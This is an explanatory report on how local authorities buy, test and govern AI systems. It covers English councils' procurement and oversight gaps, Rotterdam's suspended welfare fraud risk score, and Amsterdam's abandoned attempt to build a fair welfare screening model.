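# How local governments oversee the AI they buy

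## How local authorities buy AI and what overseeing it requires

Many local authorities (municipal, county and regional governments) now use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick benefit claims for investigation, rank people who need housing, estimate the danger to a child, answer residents' questions and write up social workers' visits. Most of these systems come from outside suppliers (companies, consultancies and sometimes universities). The authority remains responsible for the decisions, so it must be able to find out how a system behaves, and to correct it or stop using it.

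Local authorities make decisions that seriously affect people's lives. Dutch municipalities pay social assistance, the income benefit of last resort, and check whether recipients qualify for it. English councils decide whether they owe a homeless family somewhere to live, who comes first on the waiting list for social housing, how much care an older or disabled person will get, and whether a child is safe at home. They also run discounts on council tax, the local property tax, for people on low incomes. In parts of the United States, counties investigate child abuse, and cities and counties share out a small supply of housing for homeless people. Demand exceeds money in nearly all of these services, so staff have always needed a way to choose whom to see or check first. AI is used to help with that choice or with the paperwork around it.

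Local government in England employs 1.32 million people and has an annual budget of £127.1 billion, according to the Local Government Association, the councils' membership body. *AI in Local Government*, a review for the University of Birmingham (Fenning, 2026), reports that core funding per person fell by 18% in real terms between 2010/11 and 2024/25. Spending on homelessness more than doubled over much of the same period.

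Councils in that position look for savings, and few can staff a project to build their own AI. One of Fenning's interviewees described authorities with only one or two people who know programming or AI. Another, based in central London, said the public sector cannot match the salaries at IBM, Google and Amazon, which are neighbours. Still, Fenning heard of one council that wrote its own tool for transcribing calls, and another that built a document translator and let other councils use the code. But among English councils using or exploring AI, 68% were paying outside suppliers or arranging to, and 27% were developing something in-house, with some doing both, according to the Local Government Association's *State of the Sector* (2025).

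### How a system arrives

Procurement is the formal process a public body uses to choose a supplier and sign a contract. Its fullest form is the competitive tender, in which the authority writes down what it needs, advertises the contract, scores the bids against published criteria and picks a winner. The authority has the most leverage during the tender, because several companies still want the work and it can make evidence or access a condition of bidding.

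Framework agreements are a quicker way to buy. A central purchasing body runs one competition and draws up a list of suppliers on standard terms. Authorities then order from the list or hold a short contest among the companies on it. *Spending wisely* (Machirori and Studman, 2024), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that works on data and AI, reports that both buyers and suppliers warned against treating a place on the list as a mark of quality. They said frameworks don't clearly show whether anyone has vetted the suppliers or their AI, or how. The listed company may also not be the developer, which puts another firm between the council and the people who know how the product works. Some suppliers bypass the official routes and sell directly to councils, with even less scrutiny.

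Councils also get AI through software they already have. Microsoft's Copilot assistant, sold as an extra licence on a subscription most councils hold, is the product named most often in the case studies Fenning collected. Suppliers add AI to other products through upgrades. An officer told Fenning of a concern about "AI arriving without us making a decision", and doubted that councils could opt out.

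The last route is free: a member of staff opens a public chatbot in a browser and pastes in a letter or case file. Fenning's interviewees knew of colleagues who had uploaded clients' personal data to such tools without permission, and 28% of the councils in the Association's survey had no policy on AI tools on work devices. Somebody has to ask questions when a council runs a tender, but not when AI arrives through an upgrade or a free tool. US cities also acquire AI that the staff who review purchases never see.

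### Five abilities

An authority's oversight capacity is its ability to know what AI it runs, inspect it, test it, change or stop it, and answer for it. To see what each of these requires, suppose a council handles 10,000 claims a year for its council tax discount and pays a company for a tool that ranks the claims by giving each a numerical risk score. Staff investigate the 500 claims with the highest scores.

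Somebody at the council first has to know that the tool exists, which service uses it and what it decides. This is easy when the council bought the tool through a tender. If the supplier of the council's benefits software had instead switched the scoring on in an update, the fraud team might think the list was simply sorted by date or amount. Councils can require suppliers to declare their use of AI, but only 27% of councils in the Association's survey did so. Another 22% discussed it informally, 26% did not require it, and 25% of respondents did not know their council's rule.

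Inspection means seeing what goes into the score and how the supplier built it. A council might learn that a claim scores higher when the claimant has moved house often. A benefits officer would see the problem, since people on short leases move a lot and have done nothing wrong. Suppliers often refuse this access. Machirori and Studman heard that they cite intellectual property, and that buyers who do not know exactly what to request tend to get a blanket refusal. Council staff raised the same difficulty two years later at a workshop described in ai@cam's *What does it take for local government to use AI well?* (2026). Councils can write policies and assess data protection risks without learning how a proprietary system was developed or where it is likely to fail. A contract can settle access in advance with an audit right, which lets the buyer or an outside examiner inspect and test the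 system.

To test a tool, a council needs more than the supplier's success rate. Suppose it investigates 500 claims the tool flagged and finds errors in 100. The other 400 are false positives, meaning the tool flagged them although nothing was wrong. The council can't judge the tool from this result alone, because it doesn't know how many errors staff would have found without it. So staff also check 500 claims chosen at random and find errors in 30. The flagged claims therefore contained errors more than three times as often as the random ones.

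The council then checks which households the 400 false positives came from. Single parents make 2,000 of the 10,000 claims but account for 200 of the false positives. If errors are equally common in every kind of household, about 10.6% of single parents with a correct claim face a needless investigation, four times the 2.7% rate for everyone else. The company could have reported only the 100 errors in its brochure and still been accurate. The council learned the rest by recording household type and paying for 500 investigations that the tool did not recommend.

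Few authorities seem ready for this work. In the Association's survey, 58% of the councils buying AI said that understanding how to evaluate products was a great or moderate barrier, and Machirori and Studman found that suppliers were left to "mark their own homework". The effort can quickly prove useful. In a Warwickshire County Council project on access to food, which Fenning reviewed, a simpler data method reached 95% accuracy, compared with 63% for the AI model.

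If the council now wants to remove house moves from the score or switch the tool off, it needs a contract that allows either, benefits software that still runs without the score, and staff who can choose cases some other way. Machirori and Studman's interviewees described buyers who had not thought through such contingencies and were then locked into contracts that were not delivering. The interviewees also saw no clear path to redress when a product fails. Staff preferences can also make a tool hard to drop. An officer told Fenning that the authority tries to commit to a use for the long term and to a product only for the short term, but that staff do not want to give up a note-taking tool they like.

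Staff can also stop a system one case at a time through human review, in which a member of staff checks an AI output before it takes effect and can reject it. According to the ai@cam workshop, reviewers need enough knowledge of the context to notice when something looks wrong, the ability to question the output, and the authority to intervene. An officer who sees a score of 87 out of 100 with no reasons for it lacks the necessary knowledge of the context, even if policy requires human review.

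Finally, a claimant asks why the council investigated her. Answering for a system means giving her a reason, putting the decision right if it was wrong, and satisfying the bodies that can call the authority to account. In England these include:

- elected members, who approve budgets and policies and can question officials in public;
- external auditors, who examine the accounts and the arrangements for getting value for money;
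- the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, who investigates complaints from individuals and recommends remedies;
- the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, which can fine an authority or order it to stop using personal data unlawfully;
- the courts, which can quash an unlawful decision.

Other countries have similar bodies with different powers. They depend heavily on what the authority can show them, and a supplier's secrecy is a poor defence. In 2020, the English Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached their equality duty because they had never satisfied themselves that their facial recognition software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential. The court found that understandable but held that it did not relieve the police of their duty, which councils share. One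 of Fenning's interviewees said of big IT contracts in general that councils try to put all the risk on the supplier, but "you don't really move the risk around".

### How English councils are placed

The Association surveyed councils from December 2024 to February 2025. Its questions went to different groups of councils, so the bases vary.

| Finding in the Local Government Association's survey | Share | Councils answering |
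|---|---|---|
| Using or exploring AI | 95% | 104 |
| Generative AI, which produces text or images | 83% | 99 |
| Predictive AI, such as forecasts about a person | 20% | 99 |
| Some use in adult social care | 44% | 94 |
| Some use in advice and benefits | 21% | 94 |
| Some use in housing | 19% | 94 |
| Workforce very or fairly ready for AI | 21% | 104 |
| Lack of staff capabilities among the biggest barriers | 56% | 104 |
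| Hard to understand how AI is embedded in a product (great or moderate barrier) | 61% | 67 |

About a third of respondents also reported some use in children's social care. These figures should be treated with caution because the sample includes only 104 of England's 317 councils (33%), and about 30 of those had not updated the answers they gave to the first survey in early 2024. Use has almost certainly spread since. The skills shortage is harder to date, but more recent sources describe it in similar terms.

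For his review, Fenning interviewed 35 people from 22 organisations between October 2025 and February 2026 and went through 101 published case studies. Twenty of the cases were in customer service and 17 in social care. The most common technology, in 30 cases, was generative AI for tasks such as note-taking, translation and drafting. Efficiency gains were claimed or expected in 60 cases. Only 44 cases included a figure for any benefit, and 14 gave a sum of money. Fenning did not check the claims independently. He points out that published case studies lean towards success, so the limited measurement is telling. It fits the Association's finding that 60% of councils using or exploring AI did not know whether it had improved their decision-making.

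Some councils have set up internal checks. Buckinghamshire created an AI governance board before it introduced Copilot, and the board met every fortnight. Officers at another authority told Fenning that an ethics board considers each project before it leaves the pilot stage, that they write impact assessments on data protection and equality, and that the data protection officer can block a project. These checks take time from people who have other jobs. One interviewee spent about seven months introducing a system that needed perhaps three days of work, and blamed the security requirements.

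The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) heard from 60 councils in four drop-in sessions on AI ethics in April 2026. MHCLG's *From engagement to delivery* (2026) reports that councils lacked the skills and training to buy, use and govern AI, and had no clear minimum standard to meet. They had plenty of guidance, but found it fragmented and too general to help with daily decisions. In practice, they often reduced ethics to data protection and other statutory duties. These councils had chosen to attend a session on ethics, so others may well be further behind.

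### The guidance, and a proposal for a taskforce

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Buying AI* (2024) had already made this complaint about guidance. It reviewed 16 pieces of guidance, legislation and policy that bear on AI purchases by English councils, and counted more than 50 terms for ideas connected with benefit to society, including 14 about fairness and eight about transparency. The documents sometimes used these terms interchangeably, and their definition of AI was unclear. Legal duties and government guidance did not always match. For instance, councils must by law consider equality, but the researchers found little on how to build that into a purchase, or on how to ask a supplier for the underlying data in order to test it.

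*Spending wisely* followed, drawing on interviews with 29 people from 19 organisations and a workshop with 17 participants. Machirori and Studman concluded that individual councils could not fix the market, and proposed a National Taskforce for Procurement of AI in Local Government, with funding for at least three years. Central government departments, regulators and the Local Government Association would take part. The taskforce would make the rules consistent, gather evidence on what councils buy and whether it works, write contract templates and assessment frameworks, and design training for buyers.

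There is a good case for acting centrally, because hundreds of councils negotiate with some of the same companies. Machirori and Studman heard that suppliers exploit the lack of shared information by overstating how widely and how well their products work. A common record of results would make that harder, and common contract terms would mean that councils don't each have to negotiate the same points. But the design matters, because one more national body could easily add to the guidance that councils already find confusing. The study also left out AI that arrives through upgrades, which is the route buyers control least, so its proposals cover that route least well.

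The government does not appear to have set up the taskforce. After Parliament's Public Accounts Committee questioned whether the public sector was ready for AI, Machirori repeated the call in *Time to reform the procurement of AI in local government* and argued that the need had grown. Several bodies have since taken up parts of the job. In November 2025 the government launched GDS Local, a unit of the Government Digital Service (GDS). One of its aims, according to Dunton's *DSIT launches 'GDS Local' unit* (2025), is to end long contracts that tie councils to a single supplier of outdated technology. MHCLG's *Introducing Local AI* (2026) describes a team that builds reusable tools and helps councils navigate the market. The ministry is also paying the Local Government Association to help produce an AI playbook and a standard template for assessing any AI tool. In June 2026, Lepper reported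 in *Information watchdog to publish guidance for councils on procuring AI* that the Information Commissioner's Office would issue its own guidance.

Guidance, templates and training are on the way, and around a quarter of the participants in the central government's AI Accelerator training programme come from local government, according to GDS (2026). The harder parts of the proposal have moved more slowly. GDS scheduled its work on supplier lock-in and the council technology market for October 2026, when it planned only to develop the measures. The joint advisory group it formed in the summer brings together GDS, the ministry and the Association, but not the regulators that Machirori and Studman wanted to include. The stated goal of the ministry's Local AI team is to accelerate responsible use of AI as well as support it, so councils that want help turning down a product are asking a team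 whose job includes speeding up adoption.

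## Rotterdam's welfare fraud risk score

Rotterdam, the second-largest city in the Netherlands, pays social assistance to about 30,000 people. Between 2017 and 2021 the city used a machine learning model to give each of them a risk score, which helped it decide whom to investigate for fraud. Outsiders know an unusual amount about this model because the city's auditor examined the project in 2021 and journalists later obtained the model itself.

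The national government was experimenting with data analysis against welfare fraud at the time. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) recounts that Rotterdam followed by hiring the consultancy Accenture to automate the search for people receiving benefits unlawfully. Accenture promised "unbiased citizen outcomes", according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an article that the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports produced with the magazine WIRED. Accenture handed over what it calls a "startup model" when its contract ended in 2018. The city then took over development and retrained the model every year, so for most of the model's life Rotterdam could work on the code without going through a supplier.

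The welfare department chose people for investigation at random, by theme (such as single men in one neighbourhood) or by risk score. It investigated up to 6,000 people a year, and the model selected up to a third of them, according to the Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023). Some people only had to show documents. Investigators visited others at home, went through their laundry and counted toothbrushes. Staff decided whether to cut anyone's benefit, but the investigation itself was a burden. Pepita Ceelie, a chronically ill 61-year-old woman whom the model flagged in 2021, had to explain why her brother had sent her €150 for her sixtieth birthday. The investigators took more than five months to close the case and found nothing wrong.

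### From case file to score

The training data came from 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. About half of the files were labeled "fraud" and the rest "no fraud." Recipients must by law report changes in their finances and living situation. The fraud label covered everyone who had broken these rules, including people who had made an honest mistake on a form.

Each person's file held 315 inputs to the model, including age, sex, neighbourhood, mental health problems, the length of their last relationship and how often they had emailed the city. About 20 concerned the person's command of Dutch or progress with the legal requirement to learn it. Another 54 came from caseworkers' subjective judgements, such as those about a person's appearance or ability to persuade others. The model could not process caseworkers' written comments, so the city converted any comment to a 1 and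 an empty field to a 0. Praise for a client's determination therefore had the same effect on the score as a complaint that the client lacked it. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes went into a fraud model.

The model was a gradient boosting machine, which combines many small decision trees, in this case 500. Each tree was a set of up to nine yes-or-no questions that gave each person a numerical value. The software built one tree, measured where its predictions missed the labels, and built the next one to reduce those errors. To score a person, it added up their 500 values and rescaled the total to between 0 and 1. The city then ranked all recipients by score and treated the top 10% as high risk. That would be 3,000 people, but on average the city investigated only about the top 1,000 each year.

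In a decision tree, the answer to one question determines which questions come next, so no characteristic has a fixed effect. Being male could raise one person's score and lower another's. This makes it very hard to tell people why they scored highly. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) presents the opinion of an independent commission convened by the Dutch foundation Algorithm Audit. In the commission's view, cities may profile welfare recipients under strict conditions, but not with a method this complex, because a city must be able to explain why it selected someone. The commission would allow inputs such as age and missed appointments. It rejected others, including sex, postcode, low literacy, number of children and assertiveness.

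### Training on past investigations

A city only knows whether people broke the rules if it has investigated them, and the people it investigates are not a representative sample. Some of Rotterdam's 12,707 cases began with a random draw, others with an anonymous tip or a themed check on one group. In a hypothetical example from Lighthouse Reports, tips uncover more violations than themed checks, and the city investigates women mostly after tips and men mostly in themed checks. The files would then show more violations among women even if women and men broke the rules equally often, and the model would give women higher scores.

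Gaps in the data cause similar problems. Age was by far the most important input, and younger people scored higher. But the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880, so the effect of age on the scores was based partly on very few examples.

Annual retraining can make such errors persist. People with high scores are investigated more, some are found to have broken a rule, and their files go into the next training set, while nobody records the violations of people with low scores. Random checks are the best protection because they select people regardless of risk, and so show how often each group breaks the rules. To its credit, Rotterdam made random checks throughout, but it mixed the results with those from cases selected by tip, theme or the model. Testing the model on the random cases alone would have shown much more clearly whether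 it worked.

### What a flag is worth

The random checks found violations, deliberate or not, among about 21% of recipients, compared with about 50% in the training data.

Imagine a city with 10,000 recipients, of whom 200 (2%) are cheating. Its model flags 70% of the cheats and only 10% of everyone else. It therefore flags 140 cheats and 980 of the 9,800 honest recipients, or 1,120 people in all. The share of flagged people who are cheating is

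(0.70 × 0.02) ÷ (0.70 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.125.

Seven out of eight people the model flags are innocent, although it does six times better than picking names at random. Honest recipients far outnumber cheats, so the model flags more of them even if it catches a large share of the cheats and wrongly flags only a small share of the honest people.

If the same invented model were tested on 10,000 old case files, half of them from cheats, it would flag 3,500 cheats and 500 honest people, so seven out of eight flags would be correct. A team that judged the model on those files and then applied it to the whole city would badly overestimate how many of its flags were correct.

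Rotterdam's real model was weaker than this one, but violations were more common there. According to internal documents that Lighthouse Reports obtained, the model was 50% more accurate than random selection. If that means it found violations 1.5 times as often as random checks, which found them in 21% of cases, about 32 of every 100 people it flagged had broken a rule and 68 had not. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance data for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh if the model did find violations that much more often, though many of them were probably paperwork errors.

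The city argued that choosing by risk bothered fewer people, and these figures lend that some support, since finding 315 violations would take about 1,000 investigations with the model and 1,500 at random. But the investigations chosen by the model fall more heavily on some groups. In an April 2021 letter to the city council, the trade union federation FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) objected that leaving everyone else alone more often does not make up for prejudiced treatment of one group.

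### The audit and the suspension

The letter was a reaction to *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), a report published a few days earlier by Rekenkamer Rotterdam, the city's Court of Audit, which examines how the municipality works. The report found that Rotterdam had no complete list of its algorithms, nobody with final responsibility for them and too little coordination between the people who built them and those who used them. The city also had no guidelines for evaluating algorithms and did not check whether they worked better than older methods.

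The fraud model was the court's main example. Nobody could trace how its developers had settled ethical questions, and recipients could not find out what part it had played in their selection. The court also warned that low literacy could act as a proxy for other characteristics, such as ethnic background, letting the model treat a group differently without naming it. According to FNV and Platform Burgerrechten, the court had found no documentation of how the model worked. The city's executive accepted all six recommendations but did not immediately stop using the model.

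Before the court's study, the city asked its internal audit service to examine the model. The auditors reached a more reassuring conclusion than the court, finding that the developers had thought carefully about preventing bias. *Vragen van de leden Bouchallikh en Bromet* (Bouchallikh, Bromet and Knops, 2021) reports this finding in an exchange between two green-left MPs and Knops, the state secretary for the interior. Knops passed on the assurance that the inputs contained no legally protected characteristics such as nationality. But the version in use in 2020 and 2021 included sex and marital status, which Dutch equal treatment law also protects. The MPs asked why a four-year-old project was still called a pilot, and the city replied that it was a pilot only in name. They also asked Knops to halt the project. He answered that municipalities were responsible for obeying the law and that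 he had no overview of the algorithms they used.

The city began to build some of the missing structure that summer. Wierenga, Verbeek and Al-Saqaff (2021), of the consultancy Berenschot, designed it in *Governance voor de verantwoorde toepassing van hoog-risico-algoritmen in de gemeente Rotterdam*. Managers would answer three questions about each algorithm:

- Is it impossible to explain fully and briefly to an average resident?
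- Does the city act on the result without human review?
- Could the city end up treating someone unjustly?

Answering yes to even one question, or being unsure, would make the algorithm high risk and require an impact assessment, but the city did not yet have a form for one. The plan also called for an algorithm expert and an advisory board. It exempted features that manufacturers build into office software, so it would have missed some of the AI that councils now get through upgrades.

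Meanwhile, the department tried to repair the model, changing its selection of inputs four times. Van Schie and colleagues compared the inputs with a list that Richard Moti, the alderman for work and income, sent out in August 2021. They found that the city had removed sex, spoken Dutch, the language requirement and psychological problems, but kept age, number of children and a mother's age when she first gave birth. The last of these still carries information about sex. Moti insisted that year that there was no bias in the model's input or output, but the city's own tests kept finding some groups over-represented among the highest scores, and it suspended the model. Lighthouse Reports dates the suspension to the middle of 2021, while the article with WIRED dates it to late that year. Since then the city has picked people at random.

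### Inside the model

The reporters had begun asking governments for access to such systems before the suspension became public. They sent more than 100 freedom of information requests across a dozen countries. Rotterdam was the only city willing to share its code, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). It also supplied the list of inputs, its performance evaluations and the handbook for its data scientists. It handed over the finished model file only after long negotiations and the prospect of a court case.

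The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy. Instead it sent charts of how each input was distributed. Officials had accidentally left the actual records, without names or postcodes, in the file behind the charts, and the reporters found them. Feathers, a reporter at the news site The Markup, points out in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that the public got a full picture six years after the model went into use. By then the city had stopped using it.

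With model and data in hand, the reporters could run the model themselves. They first compared the scores of real groups, such as men and women. Then they made two copies of the whole dataset, set everyone in one copy to male and everyone in the other to female, and scored both. Any difference now had to come from sex alone. They did this for all 315 inputs, and repeated the tests on artificial data to check that the results did not depend on the training records. (Which differences count as unfair is a harder question, and one that Amsterdam later faced with its own model.)

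People who struggled with Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be rated high-risk as people who spoke it well. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men, and people with money problems were more than twice as likely as those without. Parents were about twice as likely as people without children, but mostly because of other traits common among parents, since changing parenthood alone made little difference. The effects added up. When the reporters gave everyone the profile of a migrant mother, more than five times as many people were rated high-risk as when they gave everyone that of a single Dutch man.

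The reporters also calculated how personal characteristics changed a person's rank on the list, where anyone ranked above 27,000 risked investigation. A typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam ranked 16,815. A woman with otherwise the same characteristics ranked 4,542 places higher. Having two children added 2,134 places, a recent break-up after a long relationship added 3,267, and trouble paying bills added 1,959, which brought her rank to 28,717.

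These tests show convincingly how the model scored people, but not how often it was wrong about each group. To measure that, the reporters needed to know whom investigators had found breaking the rules, and the city would not tell them. If young mothers did break the rules more often, some of the gap in scores would reflect that, but the city's records are a poor guide to whether they did because past cases were chosen in a biased way. Some of the made-up people in the tests were also unlikely, such as a pensioner with a toddler.

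Annemarie de Rotte, the city's director of income, accepted the main findings and said the city had reached similar conclusions. The city agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, and conceded that a model could never be entirely free of bias. In 2023 it was still working on a replacement, which it wanted to be as transparent as possible and easy to explain. By then it had introduced a public register of algorithms, which the Court of Audit examined in 2024.

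### What the city could do, and what its auditor added

Rotterdam had the code, inputs and data it needed to inspect the model, but it used this access poorly. Half the people in the data had a 0 as their native language, and de Rotte said the city did not know what the 0 meant. In that sense, even the department did not fully understand the model it was running. The city as a whole had no list of its algorithms.

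Rotterdam also had staff who could test the model, and they did. Nobody ran the code's built-in check for bias by sex, age, neighbourhood and relationship status, although the city did carry out similar tests. More importantly, there seems to have been no agreed test result that would require the department to stop using the model. The department kept using it even though its evaluations showed that the model was weak.

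The city was good at changing and stopping the model. It could remove inputs without asking Accenture, and when it stopped using the model, random selection was already in place to replace it. It was worst at accounting for the model. Another recipient, whom the Pulitzer Center's article calls Oran, asked for his scores after the city accused him of fraud and waited five months for them. The scores put him in the top 15%, but the city had picked him in a themed check of single men, without using the model.

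The Court of Audit's advantages over the welfare department were independence and a wider view, not better technology. It could compare the project with the rest of the municipality and ask whether the city needed the model at all. It could not order the city to switch the model off, but rules in the municipal gazette, the Gemeenteblad (2021), require the body concerned to respond to the court's provisional findings and say which recommendations it accepts. The court then explained its report to a council committee, so elected members heard about the risks from someone other than the people running the model.

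The court also didn't need the model file to spot the problem with literacy. Van Schie and colleagues argue that a city can catch such inputs before launch by reading the list of inputs with the history of its welfare policy in mind. This takes little work, and Rotterdam should have done it in 2017. But the list doesn't show how much an input affects a particular person's score. Sex ranked only nineteenth by the city's own measure of importance, with a tenth of the weight of age, yet it moved the typical man more than 4,500 places closer to an investigation.

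## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare screening model

Amsterdam began designing its own welfare model, Smart Check, in 2019, while Rotterdam's was still in use. The city's own staff built it, tested it for bias and tried it on real applications for a few months in 2023. The results were poor, and the city dropped it.

Most of what outsiders know about the project comes from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) covers the story, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical detail. The reporters asked for the code and documents in January 2023, and the city complied at once. Privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, so the reporters designed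 tests, and the city ran them and sent back the totals. The reporters had to place some trust in these numbers. They saw no sign that anyone had altered them, but the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

### How Smart Check screened an application

Rotterdam scored people already receiving benefits, whereas Amsterdam's Smart Check screened new applications. Normally a caseworker reads each application and refers suspicious ones to the enforcement department. Investigators there can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit unannounced, which may delay payment. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser at the city. Amsterdam wanted a model to take over the caseworker's first selection, flag fewer applications and be right more often. The city projected savings of €2.4 million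 a year and up to 125 fewer residents facing debt collection.

The model used 15 pieces of data, including the applicant's assets, number of addresses on file and earlier benefits. The city left out age, sex, nationality and postcode. An application that scored above 0.56 received the label "worth investigating". According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the system in the Algorithm Register, one enforcement officer then decided whether the application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and an employee of the income department made the final decision. Staff could also refer applications that the model had passed, and the city trained them not to trust the model's output too readily.

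The city chose a type of model called an explainable boosting machine because people can see how it calculates a score. Like Rotterdam's model, it combines many small decision trees, but each tree uses only one input (or, in some versions, a pair). Adding up all the trees for one input gives a curve that shows how many points each value of that input contributes to the score.

Suppose every applicant starts at −1.0. One applicant gets 0.9 points for having many addresses, 0.6 for her assets and −0.1 for an earlier benefit, and the other 12 inputs cancel out. Her total is 0.4, which a standard formula converts to a score between 0 and 1:

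1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.4)) ≈ 0.60.

That is above 0.56, so the model flags her. If her addresses had added nothing, her total would have been −0.5 and her score 0.38. An officer can tell her that she was flagged because of her addresses, an explanation that was nearly impossible to give with Rotterdam's model. But the curve doesn't show whether people with many addresses deserve more suspicion, or whether migrants have more addresses than other applicants.

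The model learned its curves from about 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of these cases as worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Rotterdam's training data had the same kind of mismatch. Amsterdam also admitted that its labels depended partly on the judgement of whoever applied them.

### The safeguards and their cost

Some of the safeguards overlapped, but they came in roughly this order:

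- From autumn 2021, the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others who represented them. After three meetings and about six months, the committee called for the project to end.
- In May 2022, the city tested the first model for bias. It then changed the training data and tested again.
- During development, the city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte, all of which approved. It also says it consulted the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam.
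- Staff wrote impact assessments on data protection, human rights and AI, and did a quick scan of information security.
- In spring 2023, the city entered Smart Check in the public register and began the live pilot.

The city put the cost of the whole project at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It called this an estimate because existing teams had done the work. If the projected savings had been realistic, a working model would have paid for itself within months.

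### Choosing a measure of fairness

For the first bias test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Whether such a test finds bias depends on what the testers count. Lighthouse Reports worked out four measures for the first model:

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
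|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flagged people, out of everyone in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged people, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged people, out of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants do worse on the last because a larger share of the flags on them were wrong.

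Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and it regarded the false discovery rate as mainly a measure of efficiency. The choice is in line with *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the city's guide for its developers. The handbook advises them to look at false positives when a system can hurt the people it selects, and at the people a system misses when it gives out help.

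The city's measure made the gap look smaller than it was for applicants who had done nothing wrong. By the false positive share, non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch ones to be flagged wrongly. By the false positive rate, which leaves out everyone who did need investigating, they were 1.7 times as likely. The two measures are linked:

false positive share = false positive rate × share of the group that did not need investigating.

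The figures imply that about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants did not need investigating. As long as those percentages differ, no model can make both measures equal across the two groups unless it never flags anyone wrongly. The percentages are based on staff judgements that may have been biased.

People with a non-Western nationality fared worst on the city's measure, at almost twice the level of people with a Western nationality. In openresearch.amsterdam's *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning*, the city uses the national statistics office's definition of non-Western countries, which covers Turkey and the countries of Africa, Latin America and Asia, except Indonesia and Japan. The model was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

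The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers. They erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Without that comparison, the city could have judged the model only against an ideal its own staff did not meet.

### Reweighting the training data

The team knew the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the bias, so they used reweighting. This method leaves the old files unchanged but gives some of them more weight when training the model.

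Take 1,000 invented files, half from Western and half from non-Western applicants. Staff labelled 200 of the Western files and 300 of the non-Western ones worth investigating. If the label had nothing to do with nationality, there would be 250 in each group. Dividing the expected number by the actual number gives each file its weight:

| Type of file | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
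| Western, worth investigating | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |

During training, a mistake on a file with a weight of 1.25 counts as 1.25 mistakes. In the weighted data, the same share of each group's files is worth investigating, so treating traits common among non-Western applicants as suspicious does less to reduce the model's errors. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions.

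This made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal on the old applications. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. Paul de Koning, a consultant who later managed the pilot, took the result as permission to continue.

But the team had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap too. The city didn't notice because it had not checked whether applicants had children. The omission is surprising because parenthood was a risk factor in the Fraud Scorecard, an older system that Amsterdam had used and abandoned.

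Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city on its AI systems, had warned officials about this kind of problem in a letter. He argued that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide unequal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain postcodes. The city could have tested more subgroups, but each further division would have left fewer people to measure, and at some point the team could not have told bias from chance.

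### The live pilot

Even careful tests on old files have limits, because applicants and their circumstances change and staff may work differently when their decisions count. A live pilot exposes these problems while the authority can still abandon the model, but real applicants may be investigated because of the model's faults.

Nearly 1,600 applications went through the model during the pilot, which ran from April to July 2023 according to the city's register entry and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The accounts also differ on the design. The Pulitzer Center's article says a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. Lighthouse Reports' account fits the register entry better, because the entry says enforcement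 officers checked the model's labels afterwards. If that account is right, the comparison with caseworkers relies on their earlier performance, which makes it weaker.

The pilot tested whether the model was fair and whether it was better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The model flagged more applications than caseworkers did, although the main purpose was to flag fewer, and its flags were right about as often. Its bias had also changed direction. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch nationals. Caseworkers had tended to wrongly flag the same groups.

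The model probably flagged too many applicants because its cut-off of 0.56 was too low, according to Lighthouse Reports. That would be expected, because the model was trained on files in which problems were far more common than among ordinary applicants. Raising the cut-off would have been easy. The reporters did not find a cause for the new bias.

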